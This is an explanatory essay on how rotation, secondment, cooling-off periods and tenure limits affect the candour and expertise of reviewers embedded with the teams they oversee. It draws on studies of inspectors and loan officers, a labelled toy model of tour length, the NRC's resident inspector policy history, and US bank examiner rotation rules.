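# Rotation, secondment and tenure limits for staff embedded with the teams they oversee

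## Why reviewers are moved, and what moving them costs

An *embedded reviewer* works alongside a team day to day and checks its work. Regulators keep inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners at large banks, and many companies place their own auditors or safety staff among the people they review. An embedded reviewer sees work in progress and hears about trouble before anyone writes it down. But being close to the team may also make her less independent, which is why many organisations limit how long one reviewer stays. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997), which oversees the country's civil reactors, described its aim for inspectors stationed at plants as "an appropriate balance between objectivity and experience". The right balance depends on how a move affects the reviewer's work and what its drawbacks are.

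### The terms, in a hotel kitchen

Suppose a hotel chain puts a hygiene officer in the kitchen of its largest hotel. She works there every day, checks the fridges, watches how the cooks handle raw meat, and can stop the kitchen from serving a dish. The food-safety office at headquarters employs her and decides whether to promote her. That office is her *home group*. Her continuous posting to this kitchen is her *tour*.

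A hotel chain practises *rotation* if it moves all its hygiene officers to other hotels on a schedule, regardless of performance. A *tenure limit* is the longest time one officer may check the same kitchen. A chain can have a limit without a schedule, in which case officers leave at different times for different reasons and the limit affects only those who stay long enough to reach it. *Secondment* is a temporary loan with a planned return, as when headquarters borrows a cook for six months to help rewrite its checklists. A *cooling-off period* is the time that must pass before a person may check a kitchen again, check one he used to work for, or take a job with one he checked. Without it, the borrowed cook could spend his six months inspecting his friends. Company auditing uses both a tenure limit and a cooling-off period. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA)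 changed its code in 2017, and according to its *Stakeholder Questionnaire*, the new text allows the partner who leads the audit of a public-interest company to serve for seven years, after which he must stay away for five.

The hygiene officer is *captured* when she serves the interests of the kitchen instead of those of the guests. Scholars of regulation often use the word more narrowly. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply it only where regulation consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A rule that benefits an industry by accident, or because regulators drifted or blundered, does not count. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict test will miss some cases, because they think observers diagnose capture far too often.

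The wider sense of capture is the useful one for embedded reviewers. A hygiene officer who has grown fond of the cooks, though none of them tried to win her over, would not count as captured under Carpenter and Moss's test, but the guests would be no safer. Their distinction between weak and strong capture still applies. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be without regulation, whereas under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. An officer who overlooks small problems but still keeps the kitchen mostly clean is weakly captured, and a scheduled move can plausibly treat that kind of capture. If her home group itself serves the kitchens' interests, the next officer will be no better.

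### What a move can do

The most familiar reason for moving a reviewer is to end a relationship before it weakens her *candour*, meaning her willingness to record and escalate an adverse finding once she has seen it. IESBA's *Close-Off Document* calls this danger a familiarity threat and warns that it may grow the longer the association lasts, though the same paragraph calls an understanding of the client fundamental to audit quality. When IESBA proposed the changes, it said it was concerned about a loss of independence "either of mind or in appearance". Moving an auditor can restore the appearance of independence even when no one doubted that she was independent in mind.

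Reviewers can be swayed without a bribe. The legal scholar James Kwak writes of "cultural capture", in which, as ProMarket summarises him, regulators lean towards the positions of people they see as members of their own group. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) reports a survey of supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities. Those who had worked in finance identified more with the financial sector, and supervisors who identified more with it performed worse at their supervisory tasks. A strong identity as a professional supervisor weakened the link. That last result is some support for giving embedded reviewers a home group with its own craft, although survey answers alone can't establish causation.

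The Dutch finding supports rotation less than it may seem to. The supervisors identified with the whole sector, and many had brought that attachment from earlier jobs. A supervisor who moves from one bank to another still works with bankers. Rotation should help most when staff are attached to particular people, such as the chef and cooks in one kitchen, and less when they are attached to a trade.

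Moving a reviewer also brings a *fresh view*, which can help even if nobody's candour has slipped. The best everyday evidence is *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014), a study of 426,831 regular inspections of Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. The 358 state inspectors arrived unannounced and checked for 55 possible violations. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, almost two (27%) more than inspectors who had been there before. The count dropped sharply on an inspector's second visit, changed little on later visits, and jumped again when a new inspector arrived.

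Jin and Lee give two explanations for why new inspectors report more violations. One is that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things, so the next inspector, who has different priorities, finds what they neglected. The other is that inspectors look everywhere on a first visit but later return to the spots where they found problems before. To separate these effects, Jin and Lee controlled for how strict each inspector was and on which items. A new inspector still reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, which they attribute mostly to the second effect. They think capture is an unlikely cause because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch set the amount, and an owner willing to bribe an inspector would have had good reason to start at the first visit.

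A Florida inspector saw a given restaurant about twice a year, far less contact than embedded staff have with their teams, and a higher count of violations is not necessarily a more accurate one. Separate evidence on accuracy comes from medical device factories, where inspection results reliably predicted later recalls only if the investigator was new to the plant (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*). In economic theory, Mueller (2010) treats rotation as a remedy for confirmation bias, the unknowing selection of evidence that fits what one already believes, because a second person who did not form the first opinion gives the organisation better information to decide on.

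A third effect starts before anyone moves, because a reviewer who expects a successor to see her work has a reason to put it in order. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, measured this at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to her corporate borrowers and rated their risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5, so her ratings reflected on her own lending. The bank's policy recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years, so officers could see a likely change coming. The date depended on when the officer had taken the firm on, not on whether the firm was in trouble, which made a clean comparison possible. A public credit registry supplied the ratings that other banks gave the same firms.

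For two years the officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and worse at predicting default. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. The optimism disappeared in the third year, and by its end firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The pattern held even for officers who kept their borrowers through the third year, so the prospect of a move was enough to change the reports. Ratings that a computer produced from financial data, without an officer's judgement, did not show this pattern.

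An officer who knew bad news about a firm had good reason to report it before her successor took over. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year afterwards managed about 15% fewer firms. If the successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported it in their first six months suffered no damage to their own careers.

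It is unclear how far this carries over to reviewers, because the officers were judging loans they had helped to make. Hertzberg and colleagues found a stronger pattern among officers who had originated more lending, which fits the idea that people hide what reflects badly on them. A pure reviewer has made no loans, but she has signed clean reports, and a serious problem that was there all along reflects badly on those reports.

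The effect also depends on what the successor can prove. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that if the facts about a borrower are soft, meaning that nobody else can verify them, management can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad outcome, so both can slacken. A hygiene officer's successor can check her dated temperature logs but not her general impression of the chef. Arya and Mittendorf (2002), in *Using Job Rotation to Extract Employee Information*, describe a different way that rotation could in theory encourage candour. Someone who is about to change tasks can report freely because the organisation will use the report to judge the next person. This works only if past reports do not follow people to their next task, whereas in the Argentine bank they did.

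Whether and when an organisation should move a reviewer depends on what it wants to achieve. To end a friendship between the reviewer and the team, it has to move the reviewer. A fresh view is easier to get, since a colleague from another site could provide one in a fortnight while the regular reviewer stays. The prospect of a successor improves reports only if the reviewer knows roughly when the change will come, so a surprise transfer loses most of that benefit.

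### What a move costs

The obvious drawback of moving reviewers is *familiarisation time*, the time a new reviewer needs to become fully effective with a team. This varies with the work. For inspectors at American nuclear plants, estimates ran from six months to two years, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. An *overlap*, in which the outgoing and incoming reviewers work together, helps the newcomer learn faster. But the employer pays two people for one post, and the newcomer may pick up the old reviewer's blind spots along with her knowledge.

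Moving reviewers also leaves posts empty while replacements are recruited, trained and cleared. If many reviewers move at once, the home group may not have enough trained people to fill the posts. Some of its experienced staff will also be training replacements instead of reviewing.

Where sites are far apart, a move means selling a house, and perhaps a new school for the children and a new job for a spouse. Either the employer pays or the reviewer does. Arya and Mittendorf's theory includes this as compensation that the organisation owes people for the strain of unfamiliar work. Without it, some leave. Resignations can cost more than the moves, because the most experienced people often have the best offers elsewhere, and because each resignation opens another vacancy and brings in a newcomer who has to learn the job. GAO worried about this at the NRC, but granted that inspectors who had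 seen several plants should become better in the long run.

The last drawback of moving reviewers is that it gives an advantage to the team, which stays while they come and go. This is easy to overlook because it appears in no budget. The team knows its own history and which questions would be awkward, while a new reviewer has to learn the place largely from the people she is checking. In the hotel kitchen, the chef who shows the new officer round decides which cupboards she sees first. He can also put off a risky change until the officer who would have understood it has gone. Reviewers catch up as they become familiar with the team, but each replacement has to start again, and a short tour may end before the reviewer has caught up.

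### How long should a tour be?

A toy model helps to show how the two main forces pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented inputs and comes from no study. Call full effectiveness 1. A new reviewer starts below that while she learns, and $L$ is the amount of full-strength work lost in this way, counted in years. Over a tour of $T$ years the average loss is $L/T$. Meanwhile her candour falls by $k$ each year, so that by the end of the tour it has dropped by $kT$ and on average by half of that. Her average effectiveness is then about

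$$E(T) = 1 - \frac{L}{T} - \frac{kT}{2}$$

Take a reviewer who starts at half strength and improves steadily until she reaches full strength after 18 months. Her shortfall over that period averages a quarter, so $L = 0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$. Suppose that she loses 3 points of candour a year out of 100, so $k = 0.03$. Rounded to three decimals, four possible tours come out like this:

| Tour | Lost to learning | Lost to fading candour | Average effectiveness |
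|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.830 |
| 5 years | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.850 |
| 7 years | 0.054 | 0.105 | 0.841 |
| 10 years | 0.038 | 0.150 | 0.813 |

A longer tour always shrinks the learning loss and always adds to the candour loss. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which happens at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{k}}$$

or, with these inputs, $\sqrt{0.75/0.03} = 5$ years.

The best tour length varies considerably with the inputs. If the reviewer needs only 6 months to reach full strength, $L$ falls to 0.125 and the best tour falls to 2.9 years. If she still needs 18 months but loses only 1 point of candour a year, the best tour is 8.7 years. An employer can estimate learning time by asking people. The yearly loss of candour is much harder to observe, and the 3 points used here are a guess.

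The curve is flat near its top. With the original inputs, any tour between about three and a half and seven years comes within one point of the best. An organisation that settled on five years and then turned out to have either of the other two reviewers would lose little more than one point. But the curve is not symmetrical. A tour of a year and a half, which ends just as the reviewer reaches full strength, scores 0.728, while one that is too long by the same margin, at eight and a half years, scores 0.828. If these inputs are roughly right, avoiding very short tours matters much more than choosing between five years and six.

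The model leaves out several things that could change the best tour length, including vacancies and a newcomer's fresh view. If every change of reviewer left the post vacant for three months, the best tour would rise from five years to a little over six. A fresh view would favour shorter tours. The model assumes that newcomers start at half strength, yet in Florida they reported the most. That is plausible for a list of 55 items that every inspector learns in training, but much less so for a reactor or a large bank, where a newcomer may not recognise a problem.

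The formula also has candour declining until the last day, whereas at the Argentine bank it declined for two years and recovered in the third. Tours with a known end date may therefore work better than the formula predicts, especially short ones, because the candid final period makes up a larger share of them.

Some reviewers grow more candid with time. A newcomer who is unsure of herself may keep quiet about a doubt she would raise at once in her fourth year. A senior reviewer may have little left to fear from anybody. In the Argentine bank, for example, the prospect of rotation made no difference to how the oldest quarter of officers reported. For people like these, $k$ is zero or negative, so effectiveness keeps rising for as long as they stay and the formula gives no best tour length.

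## Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The NRC has kept *resident inspectors* at American nuclear plants since 1978. A resident works full time at one plant, lives close by and can walk into the control room without an escort. Her home group is one of the NRC's regional offices, which also sends specialists to inspect alongside her. The NRC has limited the length of her tour for most of that time, and it has changed the limit often:

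| When | Longest tour at one site | Main reason the NRC gave |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping residents |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Risk that forced moves would drive inspectors out |
| 1988 | 5 years, as a "desired maximum" | Objectivity, a fresh look, and a supply of experienced staff |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

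The NRC cited objectivity when it set the first tenure limit and when it restored one in 1988. Whenever it relaxed the limit, its main reason was money or staffing.

### Why the NRC put inspectors at the plants

Until 1978 inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records. As GAO pointed out in *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), the NRC therefore had to rely heavily on what the owners told it. A 1977 study compared five arrangements, from visiting inspectors to a permanent watch in every control room, and recommended a full-time inspector at each site. The first 20 residents started in 1978. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 the NRC came under heavy pressure to cover the remaining sites, and by the end of 1982 it had residents at 82 sites.

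GAO supported placing resident inspectors at plants but expected them to find it hard to stay objective, especially where one worked alone. A resident would soon be on first-name terms with most of the staff and might come to feel part of the plant's organisation. "He may even begin to defend the plant against outsiders", GAO wrote, because he might hear a question about the plant as a criticism of his own judgement. The Argentine loan officers had a similar motive for hiding bad news, and it can exist without friendship. Advising the owner also gives a resident a stake in whether the advice was good, and GAO found NRC officials divided over whether a resident who saw a violation coming should warn the owner or wait and issue a citation.

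The NRC's code of conduct was meant to limit friendships between resident inspectors and plant employees. A resident had to be careful about whom his family socialised with, which clubs his wife joined and who his children's best friends were, even if the plant's employees were the only people in town with similar backgrounds. GAO thought the code necessary, but warned that it could make residents unhappy and the posts harder to fill.

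### Three years, then five

The three-year limit was one of several early precautions. The NRC also planned to have at least two residents at every operating site, though its budget did not allow this everywhere. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), written for the commissioners by the NRC's senior staff official at the time, reports that turnover among the first residents was high, as were inflation and mortgage rates, and that federal moving allowances did not cover the cost of a move. It adds that in 1981 the NRC extended the limit to five years and put residents on a salary scale three steps above the normal one.

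According to GAO, the NRC had also concluded that objectivity had not been a problem and that a second resident at many sites would reduce the risk. The NRC had little experience to judge from in 1981, because the first residents had arrived in the summer of 1978. None had served much more than three years, and most had served less.

Residents would still have to move after five years, and the NRC wanted to pay more of the cost. In December 1981 it asked Congress for permission to cover mortgage points, interest on bridging loans and title insurance. The Senate agreed, but the House-Senate conference committee dropped the proposal. The government's budget office and its property agency had both opposed it, partly because it favoured one small group of federal employees. The NRC expected its yearly relocation costs to rise from about $600,000 to between $880,000 and $1.4 million, in a programme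 that cost $11.4 million in 1982. Congress asked for a study instead, and in April 1983 the NRC reported that an average resident would lose about $7,700 by moving. The NRC had already begun to let regional heads extend tours case by case.

### What GAO found in 1983

GAO studied the relocation policy between October 1982 and July 1983, when the first residents were approaching five years on site. It interviewed 21 residents, as well as former inspectors, officials of six electricity companies and three citizen groups. It chose the inspectors partly for ease of access. The residents also had an interest in the outcome, since a forced move would have cost them money.

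Resident inspectors generally told GAO that it took them one to two years to feel comfortable at a site. Plant designs and companies' operating procedures were not standardized, so a resident who knew one plant well still had much to learn at the next. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noted early on, which led them to deeper problems. If that is right, a resident on a short tour, as well as starting slowly, may leave before she can make her most valuable findings. Under the original three-year limit, a resident who needed two years to feel comfortable would have had one year left.

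These figures are people's impressions of their own progress, and nobody checked them against the quality of the inspections. They are still the best available figures for how long it takes to get to know a nuclear plant, and the 18 months in the toy model is the middle of their range. Better training might shorten that time. In 1979 GAO found that the NRC trained every resident bound for a pressurised water reactor, a common type, on a simulator of one manufacturer's design, even if another company had built the plant, and taught them nothing about the plant's layout. GAO suggested that residents attend the operating companies' own courses. That would speed up learning, but residents would then learn about the plant from the people they were about to inspect.

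GAO's strongest evidence against compulsory moves was a November 1980 memo by the head of the NRC's inspection office. Over the previous year the NRC had lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been ordered to move to a plant or expected to be. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training, so many posts were vacant or filled by trainees. Four former inspectors told GAO that they had quit rather than relocate.

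The jump is large, but it concerns inspectors the NRC was sending to live beside a plant for the first time. Existing residents might have minded a second move less, because they had already accepted that life, or more, because they had bought a house and settled their children. GAO acknowledged that the NRC had not yet enforced the five-year limit, so there was no direct evidence of its effect on resignations.

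Of the 32 inspectors who became residents in the programme's first year, only nine were still at their first site when GAO counted. Fourteen had moved voluntarily to other NRC jobs, six had resigned and three had retired. A five-year limit would have forced out at most nine of them, because the rest had already left. A limit that affects so few people has smaller drawbacks than GAO feared, but it also adds less independence than its supporters hoped.

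GAO thought that the NRC could protect objectivity in cheaper ways, which some regional offices were already using:

- giving each resident a new supervisor every three years;
- having supervisors visit the plants monthly instead of quarterly;
- sending residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time.

Most of the 21 residents liked the idea of visiting other plants. One said that cleanliness inspections depend on judgement, and that seeing other sites helps a resident decide whether a plant is clean enough. GAO also reported that Canada had kept two inspectors at every plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and that the Canadian regulator knew of no potential case of lost objectivity.

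The alternatives would provide some of the benefits of rotation. Visits to other plants would recalibrate a resident's standards, and a new supervisor would take a fresh look at the resident, though not at the plant. But the resident would keep her ties to the plant's staff, and she would not have to worry about what a successor might find. GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them and keep the right to move individual inspectors. Many years later, GAO took a different position on bank supervisors.

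The NRC accepted the recommendation, and from January 1984 it set no fixed length for a tour. By 1986 it required each resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting elsewhere and supervisors to visit each site at least once a quarter. GAO had suggested more time elsewhere and more frequent visits. The government meanwhile improved moving benefits and, in 1987, added a service that could buy an employee's house. With moving now easier, the NRC made five years the desired maximum tour in 1988.

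### The staff figures of 1997

In March 1997 the commissioners asked whether the policy had produced a stable or improving programme. Callan's answer was discouraging. The NRC then had 170 to 175 residents, and it was losing more of them each year:

| Fiscal year | Left the NRC | Took another NRC job | Total losses as a share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 4 | 15 | 11.0% |
| 1995 | 8 | 16 | 13.5% |
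| 1996 | 8 | 19 | 15.5% |
| 1997 | 17 | 22 | 22.3% |

Only one of the 17 people who left the NRC in 1997 was retiring. Ten were senior residents, who lead the work at a site, and that was more than had left in the previous three years combined.

Between April 1994 and November 1997, the average time that ordinary residents had spent at their current site fell from 1.79 years to 1.36. For senior residents it fell from 2.33 years to 2.13. Residents said they needed one to two years to learn a plant, so many of those on duty in 1997 can't have finished learning theirs. Average total time in the programme also fell, from 3.01 years to 2.66 for ordinary residents and from 7.46 to 6.88 for senior residents.

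The NRC was also running short of replacements. Vacancy notices drew almost no internal applicants. Its development programme could not supply enough people, so the agency often sent recruits to a site within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job. The commissioners had just cut that programme's staffing by half.

Callan did not blame the five-year limit for the losses, and his figures suggest that it played a small part. If every resident stayed the full five years and arrivals were evenly spread, the average time served at any moment would be two and a half years. Senior residents were not far below that average, but ordinary residents had served only 1.36 years on average, so most of them must have been leaving long before they reached the limit. A limit can still cause early exits, because someone who knows she must move eventually may take the first good job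 that comes up, but Callan's data do not test this.

Two-thirds of the residents who left their posts over the four years moved to other jobs inside the NRC. The agency partly wanted these moves, because one aim of the 1988 policy was to bring experienced residents back into the regional offices and headquarters. However, each move left a plant with a newcomer.

Callan's paper also shows how much of the burden of rotation comes from having to move house. Like the resident inspectors, the NRC's headquarters project managers dealt with the companies regularly and had a desired maximum of five years on one plant, but they could change plants without moving.

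### Seven years, to save money

In August 1997 the commissioners approved a budget that suspended the five-year policy for two years and saved $1.75 million. According to a footnote, the suspension could also serve as a trial of longer tours. A year later, before the trial could have shown much, the commissioners set a seven-year maximum for new tours and let serving residents choose to stay that long. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998), the memo that records the decision, attributed it to "the realities of the budget situation". The commissioners left open a return to five years if money allowed, but the seven-year limit lasted 27 years.

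Staffing later improved, but the limit stayed at seven years throughout, so it can't explain the improvement. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*, annual turnover fell from 46% in 2007 to 13% in 2012 among ordinary residents, and from 26% to 14% among senior residents, not counting moves between sites. In 2012 the NRC kept its resident posts filled 99.4% of the time, and for the first time since at least 2007 no site fell below 90%. The NRC credited the state of the economy and its own efforts to keep people.

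The same data suggest that the limit starts to matter when people want to stay. By 2012 residents had been at their sites for an average of 3.0 years and senior residents for 3.6. If arrivals were steady and everyone stayed the full seven years, the average would be 3.5, so many senior residents were probably on course to reach the limit. This is only a rough check, because arrivals had been uneven. A tenure limit may therefore remove experienced people mainly in years when the agency could have kept them.

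### Repeat tours and the inspector general

By 2024 the NRC was again struggling to fill posts. Its *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2024 Commission Papers* include a paper on a legislative proposal about recruiting, keeping and relocating residents, more than 40 years after the 1981 attempt. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) required regional offices to count the residents with exceptions to the seven-year maximum, those with exceptions to a four-year minimum, and those on a second, non-consecutive tour at the same plant.

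That year the NRC revised chapter 2515 of its inspection manual, which covers inspections at operating reactors, to let senior managers approve repeat tours at one plant, including consecutive ones. Managers were to consider, among other things, whether other qualified candidates were available and whether the plant's senior leaders had changed. Considering changes in leadership makes sense if the concern is attachment to particular people, since residents have fewer personal ties that could affect their judgment when the management is entirely new. But two consecutive seven-year tours would keep a resident at the same plant for 14 years. The NRC did not change chapter 0102, which sets the seven-year limit and the standard for objectivity.

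A complaint soon brought the two chapters into conflict. An inspector had finished a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then accepted a tour at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The complainant argued that the inspector could not be objective after such a long connection with the company. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the agency, did not find that the posting broke NRC policy (*Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2025). Managers had weighed the factors in the revised chapter and were entitled to approve the posting.

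But the Office of the Inspector General found the guidance inconsistent and warned that this can create the appearance of a conflict of interest. It also noted that one of the inspector's jobs between the tours might have looked like work on the company's affairs. The episode shows how the lack of a cooling-off period can weaken a tenure limit. The inspector had left the first plant on time, but the NRC had no firm rule about how long inspectors had to stay away from the company. The investigation examined whether managers had followed the rules, not whether the inspector had become less candid.

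### Ten years

In August 2024 the commissioners told staff to find out how other agencies handled similar posts. The NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that none of them was concerned about objectivity. The closest match was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that oversees safety at the country's defence nuclear sites and has two residents at each of five sites. Its guidance had called for tours of three to five years, though it did not strictly enforce this. It dropped the limit in 2022, having judged that objectivity was "not a concern when weighed against maintaining positions staffed". This judgement about priorities is not evidence that long-serving residents stay objective.

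The Department of Energy places facility representatives at its own sites with no limit on how long they stay, and most spend their whole career at one facility. The Department of Agriculture also sets no limit for its more than 6,500 food inspectors in slaughterhouses and other plants, and most move on after about four years. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service limits tours to between two and four years, with some extensions. It does so to make unpopular overseas posts easier to staff, so its limits provide little evidence about independence.

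The comparison is also weak evidence that longer tours help fill posts. The Department of Energy had no limit, yet it had trouble staffing these positions and hired contractors to complete the work. The Safety Board had no limit after 2022 and still had to advertise some positions repeatedly. Several of its residents had quit at the end of their tours, usually because they didn't want to move back to the Washington area. An agency without a limit still has to persuade people to move to remote sites.

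The commissioners nonetheless raised the limit on tours to ten years on 16 September 2025. In *Staff Requirements*, the memo recording the decision, Safford (2025) attributed the change to "continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions". Hanson (2025) had argued in a June vote, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, that having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. Neither document mentions objectivity.

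The same memo contains two measures that could help with staffing regardless of the tour limit. The commission opened applications to people with backgrounds in the physical sciences as well as engineering. It also told staff to let residents work remotely full time for up to three years after a tour ends, as standard practice. A resident could then leave the plant without having to sell her house and move at once, which removes much of the hardship of relocating that had driven the argument since 1981. The commission changed the limit without waiting to see how much this would help under the old one.

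Seven months after the September 2025 vote, the NRC's inspection manual still had no ten-year limit. The manual's contents list of 14 April 2026 gave chapter 0102 a date of 18 March 2025, before the vote (NRC, 2026). A similar delay followed the 1998 decision, when the NRC took ten months to write a policy on the length of assignments into the same chapter (NRC, *Change Notice 99-010*, 1999). The agency may have revised chapter 0102 since April. It reissued chapter 2515 in June 2026, but the limit belongs in chapter 0102.

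### Could the NRC have seen a loss of objectivity?

In 1981 the NRC treated the absence of trouble as a reason to lengthen tours. In 1997 Callan drew nearly the opposite lesson, writing that the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep residents objective. The absence of trouble fits both views, so to choose between them the NRC would need some way to tell whether a resident is becoming less candid.

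In 1983 GAO reported that the NRC had found no significant problem with its inspectors' objectivity, but described the agency's tests as limited. The NRC then wrote a manual chapter on the subject, dated June 1986. Under the chapter, each resident's supervisor at the regional office assessed her every year against a list of criteria, looking for patterns instead of single events. A resident did well if she checked what the company told her and used moderate language about it. The supervisor was to worry if the resident became protective of the company or hostile to it, or if the violations she reported changed without explanation while the plant's performance seemed the same.

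These criteria would probably catch some lapses, such as a resident repeating the company's account unchecked or arguing its case against other inspectors. The NRC also caught plain misconduct. It suspended one regional inspector for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting the company's plant because he had accepted free show tickets from a company employee.

However, a reviewer who loses candour mostly leaves things out, and a supervisor 200 miles away can't easily notice an omission. Much of what the regional office knew about a plant came from the resident, who was often a main contributor to the NRC's periodic assessment of it. If she went easy on the plant, both its performance and her own would look steady.

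Other criteria rewarded residents for judging the significance of events much as regional managers did and for supporting the NRC's final decisions. These criteria count against a resident who is more worried than her managers, and they can't reveal a bias that she and her managers share. Under the chapter, supervisors were also to count it in a resident's favour if colleagues who worked with her on the plant assessments said nothing about her objectivity.

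Gradual change would be even harder to see. A resident who lost 3 points of candour a year, the rate guessed in the toy model, would look much the same at each annual review, and over a long tour she might have several supervisors, none of whom had known her at the start. The NRC could not rely on inspection results either, since GAO had noted in 1979 that the agency had no definitive way to measure how effective its inspections were.

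The NRC's modern measure has a different weakness. One of the 17 metrics the agency uses to judge its own reactor oversight is called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". Going by the name, it tracks whether residents get experience beyond their own plant, much as the old rule required them to spend a week a year elsewhere. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reported that it was red for 2025, the worst rating. Staff attributed this to the government shutdown late in the year and expected the metric to return to green in 2026. The explanation is plausible, because the metrics for completing inspections and issuing reports on time also turned red. But a metric of this kind records whether residents got the experience that is supposed to keep them objective, so it could be green every year even if they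 were becoming less candid.

The NRC's experience is reasonable evidence that blatant partiality is rare among residents who have a colleague on site, frequent contact with a regional office and visits from specialists, but poor evidence that they stay candid over seven or ten years. No resident had served that long when the agency first concluded, in 1981, that objectivity was not a problem, and the agency has had no test that would detect a slow decline.

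The NRC could run a better test with records it already keeps, which show when each resident arrived at and left each plant and what she reported there. It could check whether visiting specialists find more problems that the resident missed when she has been at the plant for eight years than when she has been there for three. It could also compare an outgoing resident's findings in her final year with her successor's in the second or third year, once the successor has learned the plant, much as Jin and Lee compared successive inspectors of Florida restaurants. Plants also change over time, so neither comparison would isolate the effect of tenure, but the NRC would learn more from either than from its supervisors' impressions. The review that the commissioners ordered along with the ten-year limit will cover only recruitment and retention.

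## Examiners assigned to large banks

American bank supervisors limit the tenure of only a few people on each team, mostly those in charge, whereas the NRC limits the tenure of every resident inspector. When a resident inspector leaves a nuclear plant, much of her knowledge of it goes with her. A bank team that changes its head keeps the examiners who know the bank, so it loses less expertise but also keeps most of its ties to the bankers.

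Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks.

### How the teams work

A large bank has a team of examiners that works on it all year, whereas examiners typically visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months and write a report. At the end of March 2024, the OCC had 28 banks in its large-bank programme and the FDIC was examining 55 banks continuously, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). A large bank's team examines one part of the bank at a time and sends the bank a letter with its findings. Once a year it reports on the whole bank and rates it from 1 (best) to 5.

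When examiners find a problem, they also have to decide how serious it is. They can ask the bank in writing to fix it, obtain a formal promise from the bank, or seek an enforcement order or a fine. An examiner who has lost her candour can record a problem accurately and still treat it as minor for years.

According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), an examiner-in-charge heads each of the OCC's large-bank teams. Under the examiner-in-charge, team leads each cover one kind of risk, such as credit risk. Specialists called lead experts work across several banks, and four deputy comptrollers each oversee a group of banks. In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank. Some teams worked in the OCC's offices and others inside the banks.

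The Federal Reserve limits what the team assigned to a bank can decide alone. It has a Board in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks, which do the daily supervision. A Reserve Bank supplies a dedicated team for each of the largest firms, of which there were 13 when GAO wrote *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). Separate "horizontal" teams examine one subject, such as capital, at many firms at once. The dedicated team proposes a rating for its firm, and a committee with members from across the system makes the final decision.

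The FDIC has an extra layer, the *case manager*, who works in a regional office and is responsible for a portfolio of banks. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), the case manager reviews the examiners' draft report, checks that they covered what they had planned to, and follows up on the bank's response. The case manager can also change the proposed ratings after discussing the change with the examiner-in-charge and getting approval from regional managers.

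### Who has to move

GAO described the agencies' rotation rules in its reports from 2017 to 2024:

| Agency | Post | Longest time in post | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Head of a supervisory team | 5 years | Someone else takes over the team |
| OCC | Examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years | Moves to a different bank |
| OCC | Team lead | 10 years in one position | May take another position at the same bank |
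| OCC | Deputy comptroller | No limit | |
| OCC | Staff under the union agreement | No limit | |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years | Stays off that bank for at least 24 months |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge of a small bank | 2 examinations in a row | Someone else leads the next examination |
| FDIC | Case manager | No limit | |

The OCC's rule for team leads is loose. Officials told GAO that someone could lead the credit-risk team at a bank for ten years and then the asset-management team at the same bank for another ten. The second team would deal with different bankers, so the rule could weaken particular friendships, but the examiner would have spent 20 years with one company.

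In August 2018, most of the OCC's large-bank staff had no tenure limit. The rotation policy covered only the managers responsible for day-to-day supervisory decisions, who made up 23.2% of the large-bank office. The rest were left out because they came under an agreement with the Treasury employees' union. OCC officials were interested in including them but had set no date for doing so. Deputy comptrollers had no limit either, although those in post at the time had served an average of about 3.5 years.

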